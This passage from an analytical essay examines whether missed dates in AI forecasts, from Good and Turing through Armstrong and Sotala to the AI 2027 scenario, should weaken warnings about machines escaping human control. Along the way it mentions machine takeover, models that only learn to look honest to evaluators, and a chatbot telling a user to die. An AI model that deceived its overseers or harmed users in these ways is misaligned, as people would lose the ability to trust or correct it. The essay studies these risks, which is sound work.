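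Undated warnings did no better, so leaving out the year does not seem to have protected them. Wiener gave no date for the loss of control, and Samuel published a refutation in September of the same year. Butler's undated warning of 1863 had been easy to dismiss for almost a century, as Wiener complained. Academics at first largely ignored Good's essay, which contained a date, but later writers on machine intelligence quoted it repeatedly. This comparison covers very few texts, and they differ in much more than their dates. Good offered a memorable name and a short argument, whereas Turing's "at some stage" talk was hard to find until 1996.

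### Whose forecasts failed in public?

The failures that had embarrassed the field by 1973 were mainly those of its promoters. Simon's ten-year forecasts of 1957 had expired, as had several shorter ones about reading print and proving theorems. The forecast of "three to eight years" that *Life* attributed to Minsky also became notorious, though he denied making it. Lighthill thought machine translation was the most notorious disappointment, because governments had spent enormous sums on it for very little. None of these was a warning that machines would take control.

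Good is hard to place on either side, because the essay in which he raised the problem of control opened with a call to build the machine early. A reader in 2001 could reasonably have counted him among the promoters. Turing was also a kind of promoter, if Gandy was right that the 1950 article was propaganda. Turing gave his warnings on the radio, so most people who knew that the article's forecast had failed would not have known about them.

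If missed dates hurt the warnings, they therefore most likely did so indirectly. The promoters' forecasts failed, researchers became cautious about predicting human-level machines, and the dangers of such machines may then have seemed pointless to discuss. Muehlhauser's account supports the first two steps, but neither he nor Lighthill supplies evidence for the last. That evidence would have to come from letters, referees' reports or funders' minutes in which someone rejected work on the dangers because of a failed forecast. A yearly count of references to Wiener's article and Good's essay would also help by showing whether attention to the warnings fell along with the forecasts.

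### Other explanations

AI also disappointed people who had never heard a forecast. According to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM, systems that impressed observers on toy problems in the laboratory failed to scale up to practical use. Someone who saw a program stack blocks in 1970, and saw it do nothing more in 1980, would have lost interest in thinking machines without knowing of any predicted date.

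Funding decisions had their own causes, though the histories that Muehlhauser read don't agree on which mattered most:

- In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation.
- In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and money for neural-network research soon dwindled to almost nothing. This weakened the case for the kind of machine that Good expected.
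- The Mansfield Amendment made the Pentagon's research agency favour work with a definite mission over basic research.

The historians also disagree about whether there was a general collapse. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The money went into expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers who could earn a living from such programs had little reason to discuss machines that surpass people at everything. On this account, success with narrow programs drew attention away from the warnings at least as much as failure did.

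These explanations are hard to separate from the missed dates, because the technical problems that disappointed the visitors also made the forecasts fail. Critics such as Lighthill measured progress against the dates, which probably made the disappointment worse, but no one knows by how much.

### How far a missed date should change a belief

We can work out how a reasonable reader should have responded to the missed dates, whatever people actually did. Suppose a reader in the 1960s is 80 per cent confident that an ultraintelligent machine is feasible and thinks that, if it is, there is a 60 per cent chance that someone will build one by 2000. By the end of 2000, no one has built one.

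There are two ways this could have happened. The machine may be impossible, which the reader had given a probability of 20 per cent. Or it may be possible but late, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 per cent. Together these make 52 per cent, so the reader's new belief in feasibility should be 32/52, or about 62 per cent. In general, if f is the original belief in feasibility and a is the chance of arrival by the date, the belief after a miss is

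f(1 − a) / (1 − fa)

If the reader had expected only a 5 per cent chance of the machine by 2000, the miss would hardly matter.

| | 60% chance by 2000, if feasible | 5% chance by 2000, if feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in feasibility beforehand | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that it is feasible but late | 32% | 76% |
| Chance that it is impossible | 20% | 20% |
| Belief in feasibility after the miss | 62% | 79% |

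The right-hand column is close to Turing's position. If the danger he warned of was equally likely to arrive in any year of the millennium after 1951, it had about a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2000. The left-hand column is closer to Good's position, though slightly less confident. Its figures imply a 48 per cent chance (80 per cent times 60 per cent), while Good called the machine "more probable than not" within the century.

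How much a missed date should change a reader's view of a warning depends on what the reader expected, whatever the forecaster said. Someone who read Good in 1965 and never believed his date would have very little to revise when it passed.

Counting Good's four forecasts as four separate failures would also be a mistake, because they covered overlapping years. Repeating the calculation four times with the 60 per cent figure would lower belief in feasibility from 80 per cent to 9 per cent, but it would count some of the same evidence more than once. The absence of the machine in, say, 1985 is one fact, however many people had predicted otherwise. Similarly, the years without the machine before 1978 count against both Good's forecast for 1978 and his forecast for the end of the century.

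### What happens to the danger claim

The danger claim is about what would happen if the machine were built, so a year in which nobody built it doesn't test the claim. A reader who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that people would lose control of an ultraintelligent machine would have no reason to change that estimate just because none had been built by 2000.

If a feasible machine will be built sooner or later, the chance that people eventually lose control falls from 24 per cent (0.8 × 0.3) to about 18 per cent. A government deciding how much to spend on safeguards should consider both the lower risk and the extra time. But nearly all readers who thought the danger worth attention at 24 per cent should still think so at 18.

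A missed date can affect the danger claim if early and late machines differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose a reader thought there was a 40 per cent chance of losing control of a machine built before 2000, when few safeguards would exist, and a 20 per cent chance for a later one. If the reader also thought a feasible machine had a 60 per cent chance of coming early, the overall risk would be 32 per cent. Once 2000 passed without a machine, it would drop to 20 per cent. If the reader instead thought late machines more dangerous, for example because faster hardware would let many copies run at once, the missed date would raise the risk. None of the three men's arguments makes the danger depend on the year.

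### Trust in the forecaster

A missed date is also evidence about the person who gave it, and the evidence is stronger if the forecaster sounded more confident. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that someone is a good judge of technology, and that a poor judge is wrong 90 per cent of the time, however confident he sounds. A good judge who calls something slightly more likely than not, say 55 per cent, will be wrong 45 per cent of the time, so after one miss the reader should be 67 per cent sure that the forecaster is a good judge. If the forecaster had sounded 90 per cent certain, as Simon roughly did, a good judge would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time, and the reader should be only 31 per cent sure. Good's careful wording ought to have protected him from most of this loss of trust.

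If the missed dates lower a reader's trust in a forecaster, that matters only where the reader was relying on the forecaster's judgment. Anyone can check Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and Turing's argument for a machine takeover each depend on a step that its author barely defended. A reader who accepted those steps because Good and Turing were brilliant has reason to reconsider them.

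Good's dates were too early because he underestimated how hard it would be to design an intelligent machine. The same mistake could have led him to underestimate how hard it would be for that machine to design a better one. If so, his missed dates count against his prediction of an intelligence explosion, although they don't show that an ultraintelligent machine would be easy to control.

### Armstrong and Sotala's case for a discount

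The best evidence for distrusting the dates of AI forecasters as a group comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started with 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected, and found 95 that included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

The forecasts contradicted each other, often by fifty years or more, but many put human-level AI about twenty years ahead. Of 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Predicting a machine in about twenty years suits the forecaster, who gets credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can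 prove him wrong. Three of Good's four forecasts also fall in the 16-to-25-year range, at 20, 16 and 24 years.

Armstrong and Sotala tested another cynical explanation, that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. It failed, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor results. People become good at judgments when they make many similar ones and quickly learn which were right, but nobody who forecasts the first human-level AI gets that feedback. They distinguished progress by "grind", steady work that managers can often schedule, from progress by insight, which hardly anyone can date. Good treated the machine as a matter of grind in his estimates of neurons and dollars, but he knew that someone would have to find the design first. Armstrong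 and Sotala cited his 1962 forecast as an example of one based simply on feelings.

The lack of feedback is also a problem for claims about danger, since nobody has practised judging how ultraintelligent machines behave. A critic could fairly say that Good had no better basis for judging their behaviour than for judging when they would arrive. But Samuel had no practice either when he said such machines would stay under control.

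### Replies to Armstrong and Sotala

Part of the finding was a mistake. Katja Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Good was therefore in both groups, along with Moravec and three others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

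Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54 per cent of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everybody else. The tendency to say "about twenty years" remained after the correction and was strongest among the people most committed to building the machine, although the numbers are small.

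The comparison with failed forecasts has a different flaw, which AI Impacts explained in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people forecast AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, the ten-year forecasts from all three years have failed, but the twenty-year forecasts have failed only from 1980 and 1990, and the thirty-year forecasts only from 1980. Ten-year forecasts then make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts. Failed forecasts will look shorter than the rest even if forecasters' habits don't change, so finding that failed and modern forecasts look the same doesn't show that modern forecasters are repeating the old mistakes.

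AI Impacts found that the earliest public forecasts were unusually optimistic. All six forecasts in its database from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. But the median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. People who expect AI soon are probably more likely to publish a date. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts estimated that such biases shift published forecasts earlier by less than a decade. Readers therefore have more reason to discount a date from a lone enthusiast than one from a survey.

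Armstrong and Sotala concluded only that people should be much less certain about any AI date. That uncertainty makes it harder to rule out the machine arriving earlier than forecasters say, as well as later, and someone planning safeguards has to allow for an early arrival.

They also did not extend the discount to claims about danger. They classed "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000" as a timeline prediction, and put the claim that typical AIs would have potentially dangerous behaviours in a separate category, which they left for later work. That claim came from the researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined it as one of five famous predictions, each assessed individually.

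### A public list of failures

Some people do not separate the dates from the dangers. The website Boys Who Cried AI has 37 records of dated forecasts made between 1958 and 2026. According to its preface, the purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication". Good's forecast appears under the heading of superintelligence, between one by Simon and one by Minsky, which puts him among the promoters.

The list also includes Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. It isn't clear that Simon was predicting a machine with general human intelligence. Quoted without the rest of the passage, his forecast looks more extravagant than it was, just as Good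 looks less cautious when his proviso is left out.

A list like this shows that confident people have been wrong about dates for almost seventy years, which is a good reason to distrust the next confident date. But it can't show how unreliable the forecasters were. According to its preface, it contains forecasts whose dates have passed without the machine arriving and forecasts that are still open. Until such a machine exists, every forecast of its arrival must belong to one of those two groups, so the list would look the same the year before the machine arrived as it would if the machine were impossible.

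### Grading *AI 2027*

Missed dates are more informative when they are used to check a forecast before its final date arrives. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. He added that detail makes a scenario less likely to come true but gives people something specific to examine.

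*AI 2027* got some of its credibility from an earlier forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recalled that in 2021 Kokotajlo had described the next five years of AI and had got most of it right, though AI beat people at the game Diplomacy three years earlier than he expected. A reader who trusts *AI 2027* more because of that success has to trust it less if its own dates fail.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, dated 12 February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the first months of the scenario. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, they had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. They judged most of their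 descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the date by lengthening the scenario's timeline. The scenario's year of rapid change began about 21 months after publication and ended after about 33. At 65 per cent of the pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

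The 65 per cent depends on how they averaged. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. The median of the individual predictions was 84 per cent. Without any allowance for slower growth, that would put the change between about May 2027 and July 2028.

One reader also complained that the whole timetable depends on an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which rested on very little data, mostly people's own impressions. Lifland and Kokotajlo's side agreed that they wanted better estimates. They explained that they had started with too high a figure for early 2025, before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. When a critic at Second Thoughts cited the low estimate as evidence against the scenario, a co-author of the scenario replied that they had mainly changed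 their minds about the size of the speed-up, and much less about how fast it was growing.

Others doubt that the measurements bear on the date. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong could not see how to get from scores on coding tasks to real software engineering, which involves much more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by years about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. The article concludes that forecasters as a group should not change their views much, even though they overestimated progress on benchmarks in 2025.

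Good also moved his date later, from 1978 to about 1994, but he never said why. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their intermediate predictions in advance and showed how the results changed their date, so readers can dispute each step. This makes it harder for the two forecasters to keep postponing the date without anyone noticing.

The grading gives much less evidence about danger. In the scenario, researchers can't tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest in the situations they check. Incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, no longer happen in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo found it unclear how far one later incident should count against this prediction, because users had prompted some of the model's behaviour. They had no score for this part of the scenario comparable to the one for revenue. The same LessWrong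 discussion includes the objection that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes seriously wrong.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. If he is right about both, the original date in *AI 2027* will have been wrong. But without a self-improving AI, the year will not have tested whether people could control one.
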